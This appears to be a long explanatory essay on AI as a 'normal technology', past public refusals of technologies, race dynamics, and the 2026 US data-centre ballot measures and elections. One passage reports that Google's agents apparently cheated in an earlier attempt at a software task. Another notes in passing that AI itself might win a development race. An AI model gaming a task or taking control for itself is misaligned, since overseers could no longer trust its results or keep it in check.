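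He still isn't worried about it. He argues that self-improvement, humanlike AI, an economic transformation and superintelligence are separate things, and that none of them guarantees another. A superintelligent system might propose a cancer drug in an afternoon, but testing a new treatment often takes thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. No system could forecast the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny differences in today's weather grow too large. Nobody knows how to make a computer check creativity the way it can check a proof.

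His team has tested the last point by giving AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that human researchers had solved but not yet published. Those researchers then judged the agents' work. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list the August 2026 result under the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". It comes from two case studies, which they call early evidence.

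The argument about drug trials is strong for medicine but much weaker for software or mathematics, where an AI system can test most of its ideas on a computer. Most people who expect explosive growth also expect self-improvement to help cause it, and Narayanan makes an exception for that case. The two sides could therefore agree about what happens without self-improvement and disagree mainly about what happens if AI achieves it.

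### Danger doesn't wait for adoption

Slow adoption offers much less reassurance about misuse. A hospital has to train its staff and satisfy regulators before it uses a new AI system, but a criminal using AI to break into the hospital's computers doesn't have to do either. Thompson accepts that AI may be normal for the labour market but thinks its risks are abnormal, partly because even developers don't know in advance what a new model will be able to do. He concludes that governments may need extraordinary powers to keep some products off the market.

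Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker can skip the slow stages, but say their case on misuse has always rested instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. They want governments to invest in *resilience*, meaning many layers of defence across society, instead of trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Nuclear controls worked, at great cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They think AI has no such physical bottleneck, since the main techniques are widely known and rival states can catch up within months.

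This weakens the hope that governments could control AI through chips and data centres. Such controls might still delay the most capable systems, and a few extra months could help defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders that time. But the power to delay a technology is far weaker than the power to decide whether it will exist.

They also disagree with Ball's prediction that competition will push people out of business decisions. Narayanan says that a world in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be a catastrophe for democracy and human dignity, even if the AI did exactly what its makers intended. He thinks laws and politics can prevent it. He and Kapoor also expect people using AI to keep up with AI acting alone in most fields, though they admit that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine.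 If running a company turned out to be more like chess than they think, companies that kept people in charge would be at a disadvantage, and laws would have to require all their competitors to do the same.

### Do the grand claims serve the people who make them?

Some critics think the comparisons with fire and farming mainly help AI companies sell their products. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. On this view, warnings of extinction help the companies almost as much as promises do, since both make the product sound powerful. The article complains that when Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, left Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone, journalists assumed that the people who build AI must know best.

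Companies that need investors have a reason to exaggerate, and outsiders can sometimes check their claims. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built a computer operating system from a single prompt for about $900. A group that included Kapoor and Narayanan examined the announcement and found that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines. The agents had apparently cheated in an earlier attempt, and Google hadn't released the code or reported any check on whether the final version copied code from the internet. The group still thought the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for a long time without getting stuck.

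That seems true of the wider industry. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* found inflated valuations and firms that overstate their use of AI, but also proven abilities, such as mathematical reasoning and predicting the shapes of proteins, and substantial revenue at the leading companies.

Pichai, Altman and Musk have a motive to exaggerate, which is a reason to ask them for better evidence. But they may still be right, and plenty of people without that motive say similar things. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, says in Mounk's *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us* that he expects a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time. Many of the economists who signed the July statement work at universities. They could still be mistaken, or be repeating what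 the industry has taught them to fear, as Prospect suspects, but critics would then have to find the mistake in their arguments.

People who call AI a normal technology can also be accused of having a motive. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The essay's writers are also turning it into a book. Some of AI's opponents dislike the label for a different reason. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) rejected it as part of a series of talks on AI in education. A teacher who doesn't want AI in the classroom may hear "normal" as an instruction to get used to it.

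O'Sullivan criticises the claim that AI is inevitable, and the charge of self-interest is stronger against that claim than against the claim that AI is powerful. Investors can wait and see whether AI is powerful, but voters who think nobody can stop it won't try to, so they will never find out whether they could have.

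## Have publics slowed or redirected a technology before?

The belief that nobody can stop a new technology is much older than AI. Scholars call it *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops by its own logic of efficiency and society adapts to the result. The Korea Times' *Humanity at precipice of the singularity* applies it to AI. The author describes how unions at the carmaker Hyundai fiercely resisted robots and then softened, calls automation irreversible, and recalls that South Korea's president had mentioned the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. A writer for Common Dreams argues instead that nobody ever needed to race towards superintelligence and that people can still refuse it. The record of earlier attempts to resist a technology, which neither writer examines, is mixed.

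### Who chooses the direction?

Daron Acemoglu, who signed the July statement, and his MIT colleague Simon Johnson make the best-known economic case against determinism. In *Rebalancing AI* (2023), an article adapted from their book *Power and Progress*, they deny that any technology has a single inevitable path. They also reject the "productivity bandwagon", their term for the idea that workers gain automatically when technology raises output.

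Their argument depends on the difference between what the average worker produces and what one more worker would add. Suppose ten warehouse workers pack 1,000 boxes a day. The owner buys robots and keeps two workers to watch them. Output per worker rises from 100 boxes to 500, but a third worker would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one or to raise pay. Other inventions make an extra worker more valuable. When Henry Ford reorganised car manufacturing in the 1910s, his factories automated much of the work but also created new jobs in design, machine operation and administration.

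If the same knowledge can lead to either result, someone chooses between them. Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to influence that choice, for example by taxing wages no more heavily than software, funding research on AI that assists people, and giving workers a say in how employers use it. These proposals concern AI's direction much more than its pace.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Economists Being Economists*, a critical review of the book, asks who "we" are when the two economists write about our choices. The question matters because a technology can be chosen without the public having a say. For example, a supermarket manager, not the cashiers, chooses to install self-checkout machines.

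### Too early or too late

Even a public with power may not know when to use it. David Collingridge of the University of Aston described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change it easily, but nobody can predict its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

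AI seems to fit this well. The Common Dreams writer imagines a water treatment plant that hands its operations to an AI agent. The agent performs very well 99 times out of 100, the human experts leave, and the fault appears only when nobody is left who could run the plant without the agent.

But governments have sometimes overcome this dilemma. American officials tested how people would react to supersonic airliners before anyone had built one, and Austrians abandoned a nuclear power plant after paying for it.

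### The airliner that Congress stopped

In June 1963 President Kennedy called for an American supersonic airliner, in response to the Concorde that Britain and France were developing. The difficulty was the sonic boom, a sudden change in pressure that follows a supersonic aircraft along the ground. According to *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999), the Air Force flew fighters over Oklahoma City for six months in 1964, making eight booms a day. The share of residents who told pollsters they could live with the noise fell from 90% after three months to 73% after six, by which time about 4,900 people had filed claims for damage such as cracked plaster.

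The test was gentle. The booms were weaker than the airliner's would be, they never came at night, and the city had an Air Force base and a large aviation centre. Two years later, after tests with bigger aircraft, a specialist estimated that 65 million Americans might each hear about ten booms a day. Officials quickly agreed that the airliner could never fly over land. Boeing and the government still hoped to sell 500 for ocean routes, down from 1,200.

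Early in 1967 William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom and ran it from his home. It never had more than a few thousand members, who wrote letters and paid for newspaper advertisements. Public opinion was shifting in their favor. In 1965 up to a third of Americans thought air and water pollution were serious problems, and by 1970 nearly three quarters did.

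In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 against more money for the airliner. The Senate followed by 51 to 46, although President Nixon had personally lobbied undecided senators, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*. Supporters tried again in May, and the House reversed itself by 201 to 195, as Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 51* records, but a week later the Senate refused again by 58 to 37. The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971) said this refusal might prove a "death blow", and it did end the project.

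Shurcliff's league can't take all the credit, since private investors already doubted the project. Aircraft manufacturers expected to lose money on it, so they had never wanted to pay much of the cost themselves.

### Nuclear power

Austria's parliament unanimously ordered a nuclear plant, and construction began at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, in 1972. In 1976 the government launched a campaign to explain the benefits of nuclear power, but it started a public argument instead, and large demonstrations followed in 1977. On November 5, 1978, with the plant finished, 50.5% of voters rejected a law that would have let it start. The margin was 30,068 votes, so about 15,000 people voting the other way could have reversed the result.

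The plant never operated. Parliament banned nuclear power within six weeks, and attempts to lift the ban faded after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The plant had cost about 5.2 billion schillings (roughly €1.4 billion in today's money). Collingridge was right that late changes are expensive, but Austrians made one anyway. A coal-fired power station built nearby then supplied some of their electricity.

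Other countries took less direct routes. In 1987 Italians voted on three narrow questions. One of the votes removed a national committee's power to choose sites for nuclear plants when the regions failed to, and Italy closed its last reactors within a few years. Germany's governments planned to give up nuclear power, postponed the plan, and then returned to it in 2011 after the Fukushima accident in Japan. The last three German reactors shut in April 2023. Switzerland also decided in 2011 to build no new reactors but let its five existing ones run to the end of their lives.

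Accidents abroad were a major reason Italy, Germany and Switzerland turned against nuclear power. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes the public will act before something goes wrong, but Austria voted against nuclear power before those accidents, and even before the one at Three Mile Island in 1979.

### Crops and cloning

Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops partly succeeded. European governments stopped approving new ones for several years around 2000, and since 2015 each member of the European Union has been able to ban farmers from growing them. Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing them in November 2005, and parliament has repeatedly extended it. But European farmers still feed their animals imported modified soya. A country that refused to develop frontier AI might likewise go on using models from abroad. Its voters would then have changed where companies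 built AI more than how AI affected their lives.

Human cloning may be the most complete case of restraint. Many governments banned it after scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and no credible report of a cloned baby has appeared since. Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that countries held back without an explicit agreement, even though she thinks cloning or genetically altering people could have made those countries more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies.

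Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, uses these cases to argue that people ordinarily hold back some valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons. Her list also includes nuclear energy, fracking and geoengineering. She calls the list a set of guesses, and it's hard to know how much money anyone gave up by not cloning people. AI also already has far more customers than cloning did.

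Restraint can also do harm. Grace notes that from the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her examples are evidence that societies can slow a technology, sometimes when they shouldn't.

### The Luddites and the bomb

People often cite the Luddites as proof that resistance is futile. They began in Nottinghamshire in 1811 and smashed about a thousand machines in under a year, according to The Victorian Web. They also tried peaceful methods. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* mentions formal petitions, public protests and letters to officials. The government responded by making machine-breaking a capital crime, and 17 men were hanged at York in January 1813. According to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, 12,000 troops were sent against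 them.

*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that the number of power looms in Britain kept rising, from 2,400 in 1813 to 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 in 1833. Weavers who worked at home on handlooms earned about 240 pence a week in 1806 but 99 pence in 1820, a fall of more than half after adjusting for prices.

English workers' resistance to machines depended partly on whether they had other work to move to. Cotton-spinning machines cut the labour needed for 100 pounds of yarn from over 50,000 hours in the early 1700s to about 300 by 1795. Spinners rioted in 1779, but the protests stopped because cheap yarn created plenty of well-paid work in weaving. When power looms arrived, weavers had no similar trade to move to.

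The Luddites also had no vote. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and the law barred workers from bargaining together. In 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand a more representative Parliament, and troops broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. So the Luddites' defeat is good evidence about people without political rights who oppose both their employers and an army, but much weaker evidence about what voters in a democracy can do.

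Nuclear weapons are a more troubling failure, because democracies built them. The United States developed the first ones in secret, so voters couldn't object until after their government had used them. Nine more countries have since acquired them. South Africa later dismantled its small arsenal, but decades of protest have not persuaded any of the major powers to give up theirs. Protest and diplomacy did help persuade most countries to promise by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and most have kept the promise.

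### What the successful cases had in common

The successes share four features, and both failures lack at least one.

| Case | Could people see it? | Who could refuse it? | What could replace it? | Military value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austria's nuclear plant | Yes, one finished plant | Voters, then parliament | Other power stations | Little |
| American supersonic airliner | Yes, and people could hear the test flights | Congress, which was paying | Ordinary jets | Little |
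| Modified crops in Europe | Yes, in fields and on food labels | Governments; voters in Switzerland | Ordinary crops | None |
| Human cloning | Yes, a cloned child would be hard to hide | Governments | Other ways to have children | None |
| Power looms | Yes | A Parliament that few workers could vote for | Handlooms, at a higher cost | Little |
| Nuclear weapons | Not at first | Governments that wanted them | Nothing comparable | Enormous |

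These are a few famous cases, so the pattern is only a rough guide, but it helps show where AI would be harder to stop.

Residents can see data centres and have already fought many of them, but they can't see a model being trained or feel it disturb their homes. Zwentendorf was also one of only three plants Austria had planned, so stopping it stopped most of the programme. But a company that can't build a data centre in one county can often build it in another. And AI often reaches people as a new feature in software they already use, so they have no obvious moment to refuse it.

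Legislatures have the power to refuse AI, but they would have to use it differently from how Congress ended the supersonic airliner in 1971. The airliner needed both houses to keep voting for money, so either house could end it by voting no. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so stopping it would take a law passed by both houses and signed by the president, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. A deadlock in Congress, which ended the airliner, now lets AI continue. This difference probably matters more than how strongly the public feels.

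Ordinary jets could substitute for supersonic ones because they took passengers to the same cities, only more slowly. Whether AI has a substitute depends on what people would be giving up. The Common Dreams article suggests separate tools for separate purposes, such as one that helps radiologists read X-rays and another that helps programmers. Such tools might provide many of the benefits without superintelligence, and they resemble the AI that Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to encourage. But if the most general systems turn out to be far better at finding new drugs, narrow tools would be a poor replacement, and refusing the general ones would mean more deaths.

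AI differs most from the successful cases in its military value. A system that finds software weaknesses can help an army attack an enemy's computers or a hospital defend its own. A government could exempt military AI from limits, as it might exempt military aircraft from noise rules. But if the same general model serves both military and civilian purposes, the exemption could allow most of the development that voters wanted to stop.

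### If we don't build it, will someone else?

According to the *race argument*, a country that slows down only hands the lead to a rival. People also made this argument about the supersonic airliner. After the Senate voted against funding it, Nixon (1971) warned in his *Statement About Senate Action Disapproving Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* of a severe blow to America's "continued leadership position in the aerospace industry".

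The rival did take the lead but gained little from it. Only 14 Concordes ever carried paying passengers, and high costs helped end the service 34 years after the first flight (Thibault, 2019, *Concorde*). Congress had given up a money-losing race, though nobody could have been sure of that in 1971. It doesn't follow that the lead in AI is worthless too. An airline can replace the wrong aircraft, but a country with much weaker AI might be unable to defend itself.

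The race argument justifies going fast only if the rival is likely to go ahead whatever others do and the two sides cannot agree to slow down together. The lead must also be worth having and last long enough to use, and losing it must be worse than the extra danger of hurrying.

Grace tests the argument with a simple game. Two players each own ten units of value, and each can spend one unit on building. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, so building is always the better choice. Grace then adds a chance that building destroys everything for both players, whoever does it. If that chance is 50%, one player can expect these results:

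| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

A player who builds alone gives up one unit and has an even chance of gaining or losing ten, for an average result of −1. Each player's best choice is now to do what the other does, so two players who trust each other should both hold back.

The result depends on the odds. If p is the chance of destruction, building against a rival who holds back makes sense only if

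9 × (1 − p) > 11 × p

which means that p must be below 45%. Against a rival who builds, it makes sense to build as long as p is below 90%.

Grace admits that she made up the numbers in her game, and one choice favours racing. The game scores extinction and losing a race equally, as a loss of ten, though extinction is surely much worse. If extinction were scored as a loss of 100, a player whose rival held back should also hold back once the risk of extinction passed about 8%. Grace cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10%. On those figures, whether to race is a close question even for a country that cares only about itself.

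The 90% threshold would stay the same however bad the catastrophe. In this game, holding back while the rival builds doesn't make anyone safer, so the race argument is still partly right. A country that is certain its rival will build has a strong reason to build too, even at terrible risk.

Another of Grace's models changes this by letting each side's safety research help the other. In one example, the rival devotes nothing to safety, and half the benefit of your safety work reaches the rival. You then do best to devote everything to safety, even though you give up any chance of finishing first, because a fairly safe victory for the rival is better than an unsafe victory of your own. This assumes that the rival uses the research. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, adds that the AI itself might win this race, rather than either country.

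The rival also might not go ahead regardless. Both sides would share the danger, and each may be racing mainly because it expects the other to. Grace observes that if the United States would slow down if it didn't fear China, then China could propose a joint slowdown and expect the United States to accept. The same is true with the countries reversed.

Governments can also influence rivals through the supply of chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the best of them. A few governments acting together could therefore slow everyone, including companies that hadn't agreed to slow down. Narayanan and Kapoor's observation that rivals catch up within months suggests that such controls wouldn't work for long. But it also weakens the case for racing, since a lead that lasts only months is worth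 less.

An AI treaty would have to let each side check on the other. Inspectors could count chips and visit large data centres, but a better algorithm would be much harder to detect, and it might let a country make the same progress with fewer chips. The treaty would probably be harder to verify than one about reactors or missiles, and it would need revising as algorithms improved.

A treaty can also bind voters who later want something else. When it joined the European Union, Lithuania promised to close its Ignalina nuclear plant. In a 2008 referendum, 91% of those who voted wanted to keep the plant running longer, but turnout was just under the required half, and the promise stood in any case. The plant closed at the end of 2009. A rival is more likely to trust a promise that the next election can't undo, so the agreements most likely to stop a race may leave later voters with less say.

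## What do voters want done about AI, and what have their votes changed?

Austrians could refuse nuclear power because they had one finished plant to vote on. Some American voters got a similar but smaller chance on November 3, 2026, when 41 local measures about data centres were on the ballot with elections for Congress and many governorships. They voted against data centres almost everywhere. But a vote against a data centre doesn't decide what should happen to AI, and opinion surveys are better evidence of what voters want done about it.

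### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans say they would accept slower AI progress in return for rules. Gallup found in September 2025 that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep safety and data-security rules for AI in place, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The question is better than most because it mentions a downside, but it doesn't specify how much slower AI would develop or what anyone would have to do without. Someone who wanted to ban superintelligence and someone who only wanted companies to protect customers' data could both agree with it.

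A smaller majority thinks AI is moving too fast. In a Fox News poll that Bevan reports in *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026), six in ten voters thought the use of AI was moving "too quickly", and a third thought the pace was about right. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected, which doesn't necessarily mean they objected to the pace.

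Whether a poll finds that most people expect harm from AI depends on the answers it offers. When NBC News asked 1,000 registered voters in February and March 2026 to weigh AI's costs against its benefits, 57% said the costs were greater and 34% said the benefits were (The Washington Times, 2026). At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults and included the option that AI's impact is equally positive and negative. In the center's *AI Topline* (2026), 420 people chose that option, 556 chose a negative answer and 238 a positive one. Pessimists still outnumbered optimists by more than two to one, but they made up only about 42% of the sample.

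People agree even less about who should be in charge. In the poll Bevan describes, 63% lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly. When Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and a third weren't sure. According to Fox News, men and older voters tended to want Congress to control AI's development, while women and younger voters preferred to let the technology industry monitor itself. In April, 51% of 1,001 registered voters said Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error, according to Fox News (2026).

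These surveys cover only Americans, who live where most of the leading AI companies are based, so the results are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but that Americans still prefer people to make the decisions that matter.

### Opposition to the building next door

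Opposition to new data centres grew during 2026. In February and March, 49% of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's respondents opposed new ones in their area, 21% supported them and 30% chose "neither". Annenberg's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) shows that in a later round, opposition had reached at least 57% in every age group. It rose most among people over 65, from 41% to 57%.

Other pollsters found more opposition. In August, 65% of 1,000 adults opposed a data centre in their community, according to survey researchers writing in The Conversation (2026). The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that a Heatmap survey published the same month found 75% opposed. The sampling error for 1,000 people is usually only about three points either way, so the two surveys probably asked somewhat different questions or reached different people. By the autumn, probably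 between three fifths and three quarters of Americans opposed a local data centre.

The opposition crossed party lines, which is unusual in American politics. In the August survey, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans were opposed. People objected mostly to the building itself rather than to AI. When the researchers asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the AI industry.

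Opposition to data centres can reflect views about AI as well as complaints about noise. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them.

### Did AI decide the election?

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, and several winners had campaigned against data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 76% of voters in NBC News' exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. AI and data centres were a "crucial" (23%) or "major" (33%) factor in the vote for Congress for 56% of voters.

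Most voters also expected AI to do society more harm than good, though accounts of the exit poll differ on how many. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) puts the share at two thirds. That looks too high given the state figures reported by the Cato Institute (2026), which are 58% in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi. A national figure of about 57% would fit those better.

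The 56% for AI and data centres was the lowest figure among five issues that voters rated separately, as Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) reports. Government corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90% and the cost of living for 89%. Voters who can call every issue major often do, but when the New York Times and Siena asked people in October to name the *most* important issue in their vote for Congress, fewer than 1% picked AI and data centres. Gallup's respondents ranked the subject tenth out of eleven, ahead of only climate change.

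Even voters who care about an issue may not change sides over it. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a local data centre, but Republicans still voted mainly for Republican candidates. The researchers in The Conversation found that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographic differences. That is some evidence that the issue changed votes, but party preference could also have shaped views on data centres. President Trump championed them, so people who had turned against him for other reasons may have turned against data centres too.

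The race for governor of Texas shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Greg Abbott, the Republican incumbent, had called Texas the future "epicenter" of AI, then announced in 2026 that the state would stop issuing permits for data centres. He lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who said his pause existed "in name only". Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs a group that warns about AI, thought Abbott would have done better if he had switched earlier, but doubted he would have won. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a centre-left technology policy group, said that calling it an AI election was "wish-casting" and that voters were judging Trump and the economy.

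Utah offers clearer evidence because the candidates belonged to the same party, so a national swing towards Democrats can't explain the result. Stuart Adams, the longest-serving president of Utah's Senate, chaired a state body that could override county zoning and had approved early plans for Stratos, an AI campus of up to 9 gigawatts near the Great Salt Lake. Residents feared for their water. In June 2026 Adams lost his Republican primary by 43% to 34%, and two county commissioners who had backed the project also lost. The results suggest that supporting a data centre can lose a politician an election where people expect it to be built nearby, but they don't show that AI decided who controls Congress.

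### Forty-one local votes

The ballot measures are easier to interpret because voters were deciding only on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that, in the final count, voters backed new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 measures. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of large industrial projects.

Other counts differ but support the same conclusion. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites a rival tracker that listed 45 measures on the morning after the election, of which 33 had passed and six more were ahead. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's count for the year up to mid-November, which was 47 measures, 46 of them limiting development. Some of the differences come from incomplete results,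 and some from what each tracker counts as a measure.

Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters rejected data centres and that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. It overstates what many of the measures do when it claims that voters everywhere except Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. Ohio held more than half of the measures. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists them all, and they come to 21 if one counts four votes in Wilmington separately and leaves out the recalls of officials.

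| What Ohio voters did | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned data centres, usually above a certain size | 11 | Granville, 82% in favour |
| Reversed the rezoning of land beside a proposed site | 4 | Wilmington, at least 79% for each reversal |
| Added a zoning review for "higher-impact development" | 2 | Sprigg, 53% in favour |
| Required a citywide vote on large developments | 1 | Grove City, 54.6% in favour |
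| Attached conditions to tax incentives, and limited noise | 1 | Perry, 87% in favour |
| Rejected an agreement with a developer | 1 | Ashville, 82% against the agreement |
| Gave non-binding advice | 1 | Monroeville, 87% against allowing data centres |

The least popular measures in the table gave residents or officials more control over large developments in general, and Harwood's defeated measure would have done the same. Voters were keener to reject data centres than to set up a new procedure for deciding on future developments.

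The measures in other states were just as varied. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) describes a measure in Wisconsin that requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Several of the seven votes in Illinois were only advisory, as was the one in New Jersey. A measure in Maine paused data centres for 180 days. One in Kansas places a ten-year ban on data centres that use over 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

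An advisory vote lets residents be heard, and a moratorium gives officials time to write rules. Only the bans and the required votes are the strongest kind of say, because they bind officials who disagree. Some Ohio voters went further and removed officials from office. In Piqua, at least 70% voted to recall each of three city commissioners, and in Urbana, 73% voted to recall the mayor. Piqua's commissioners had used an emergency vote in 2025 to approve a $1 billion data centre for Meta without the usual three readings.

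No state voted on AI itself. The Cato Institute writes that the data-centre measures were the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot. Campaigners in Ohio proposed a statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts, but it didn't qualify for the 2026 ballot.

### How Trenton got its vote

In late 2025, officials in Trenton, a small city between Cincinnati and Dayton, were reviewing plans for a data centre on 141 acres of former farmland. Barry Blankenship, a resident, wanted the public to decide, but the city's attorney called a vote on such an administrative decision "highly unlikely", according to the Journal-News article *Could a data center in Trenton be put to a public vote?*. Blankenship's group had to apply to the city before asking neighbours what they thought, because the council had passed a "do not knock" rule earlier that year.

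The group then tried petitioning to amend the city's charter and collected 336 valid signatures. The charter required signatures from 10% of the city's "electors", which meant 820 if electors were everyone entitled to vote, or 128 if they were only the people who had voted at the last election. The county prosecutor's office favoured the lower number. In August 2026 the council chose the higher one and rejected the petition (WVXU, *Why did Trenton Council reject a ballot petition to ban data centers?*, 2026). The Ohio Supreme Court then ordered the city to hold the vote.

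City leaders offered residents a cut in property tax, a discount at the new YMCA and a freeze on some new taxes until 2035 if the ban failed and both of the data centres planned for Trenton went ahead, according to WVXU's *Data centers are on the ballot in Trenton* (2026). The ban passed with 80% of the vote, although the developer Prologis and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce helped pay for a campaign against it.

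The amendment bans building any data centre that draws more than 25 megawatts. It ended the city's plan to annex 600 acres for a 1,000-megawatt Amazon site, according to WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026). But that land still belongs to two neighbouring townships, and Amazon could ask them for permission to build there instead. Trenton's residents might then live beside the data centre without the benefits the city had offered.

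It isn't yet clear whether the ban applies to the 250-megawatt data centre that Prologis had already begun. The company says it doesn't. Nick Owens, a lawyer whose group helped with ten such campaigns in Ohio, thinks the ban could limit the project to 25 megawatts because builders had only prepared the site. The dispute is about *vested rights*, which let a developer finish a project under the rules in force when it began. Ohio's courts haven't settled when a developer acquires these rights for a project this large, according to WCPO's *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*.

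A ban may also fail to protect residents from higher electricity bills, the cost they mention most, even if it keeps the noise away. Trenton's mayor argued in 2025 that bills would rise wherever the data centre went on the utility's network, because the company spreads the expense across all its customers.

A small city with the legal power to refuse a data centre may still be unable to afford a defeat in court. Urbana's council had already changed its rules to block a data centre planned by Thor Equities, and the company sued in June. It has offered the city $50 million to settle and let the project go ahead. If Urbana keeps fighting, it could owe more than $100 million in damages, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026).

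### Texas, Georgia and Ohio

State governments can do much more than cities, so the elections for governor may matter more than all 41 measures. Hinojosa promised to halt approvals of data centres in Texas until the legislature passes protections. Keisha Lance Bottoms won in Georgia after supporting a statewide moratorium. Hafeez reports in *Ohio voters pass charter amendments to ban hyper-scale data centers* that Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, favours a statewide moratorium until lawmakers add safeguards.

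Texas is the most important of these states for the pace of AI. GLJ Research estimates that it accounts for roughly a quarter of the data-centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030, according to the Free Press Journal. A halt there wouldn't remove the whole quarter, because some projects already have permits and others would move, but it would still affect far more computing power than a ban in Trenton.

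Abbott's pause shows that such promises can fall short. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that Texas kept issuing some permits after he announced it, and the state then shut down the automatic system that had issued them. The effect of Hinojosa's pledge depends on how she defines an approval and on what the legislature will pass.

Data centres were also a central issue in Ohio's Senate campaign. The Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him. A month earlier, a Bowling Green State University poll had found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Brown will be able to vote on the issue in Congress, but a senator has little power over where a county lets a company build.

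### What the industry's money bought

Two networks of *super PACs*, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, took opposing sides on AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wants light national regulation in place of state laws. Its backers include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules. Half of the $80 million its main fund raised came from the AI company Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

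NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of the 48 candidates it backed for Congress won. Public First spent over $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. These totals greatly overstate the success of Leading the Future, the industry's group, because it spread its money among many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won anyway.

Leading the Future did worse in close races. Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina lost in a heavily Republican state, despite $4.8 million from two committees linked to the network, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Republican House candidates in Montana and North Carolina also lost, despite more than $500,000 each from the network. The money wasn't enough for these candidates to win, but their defeats don't prove that it hurt them, because most Republicans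 in close races did badly.

Its best-known success came in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and he lost. But Public First spent more, $15 million, supporting him, so it's hard to credit the result to the industry's spending alone.

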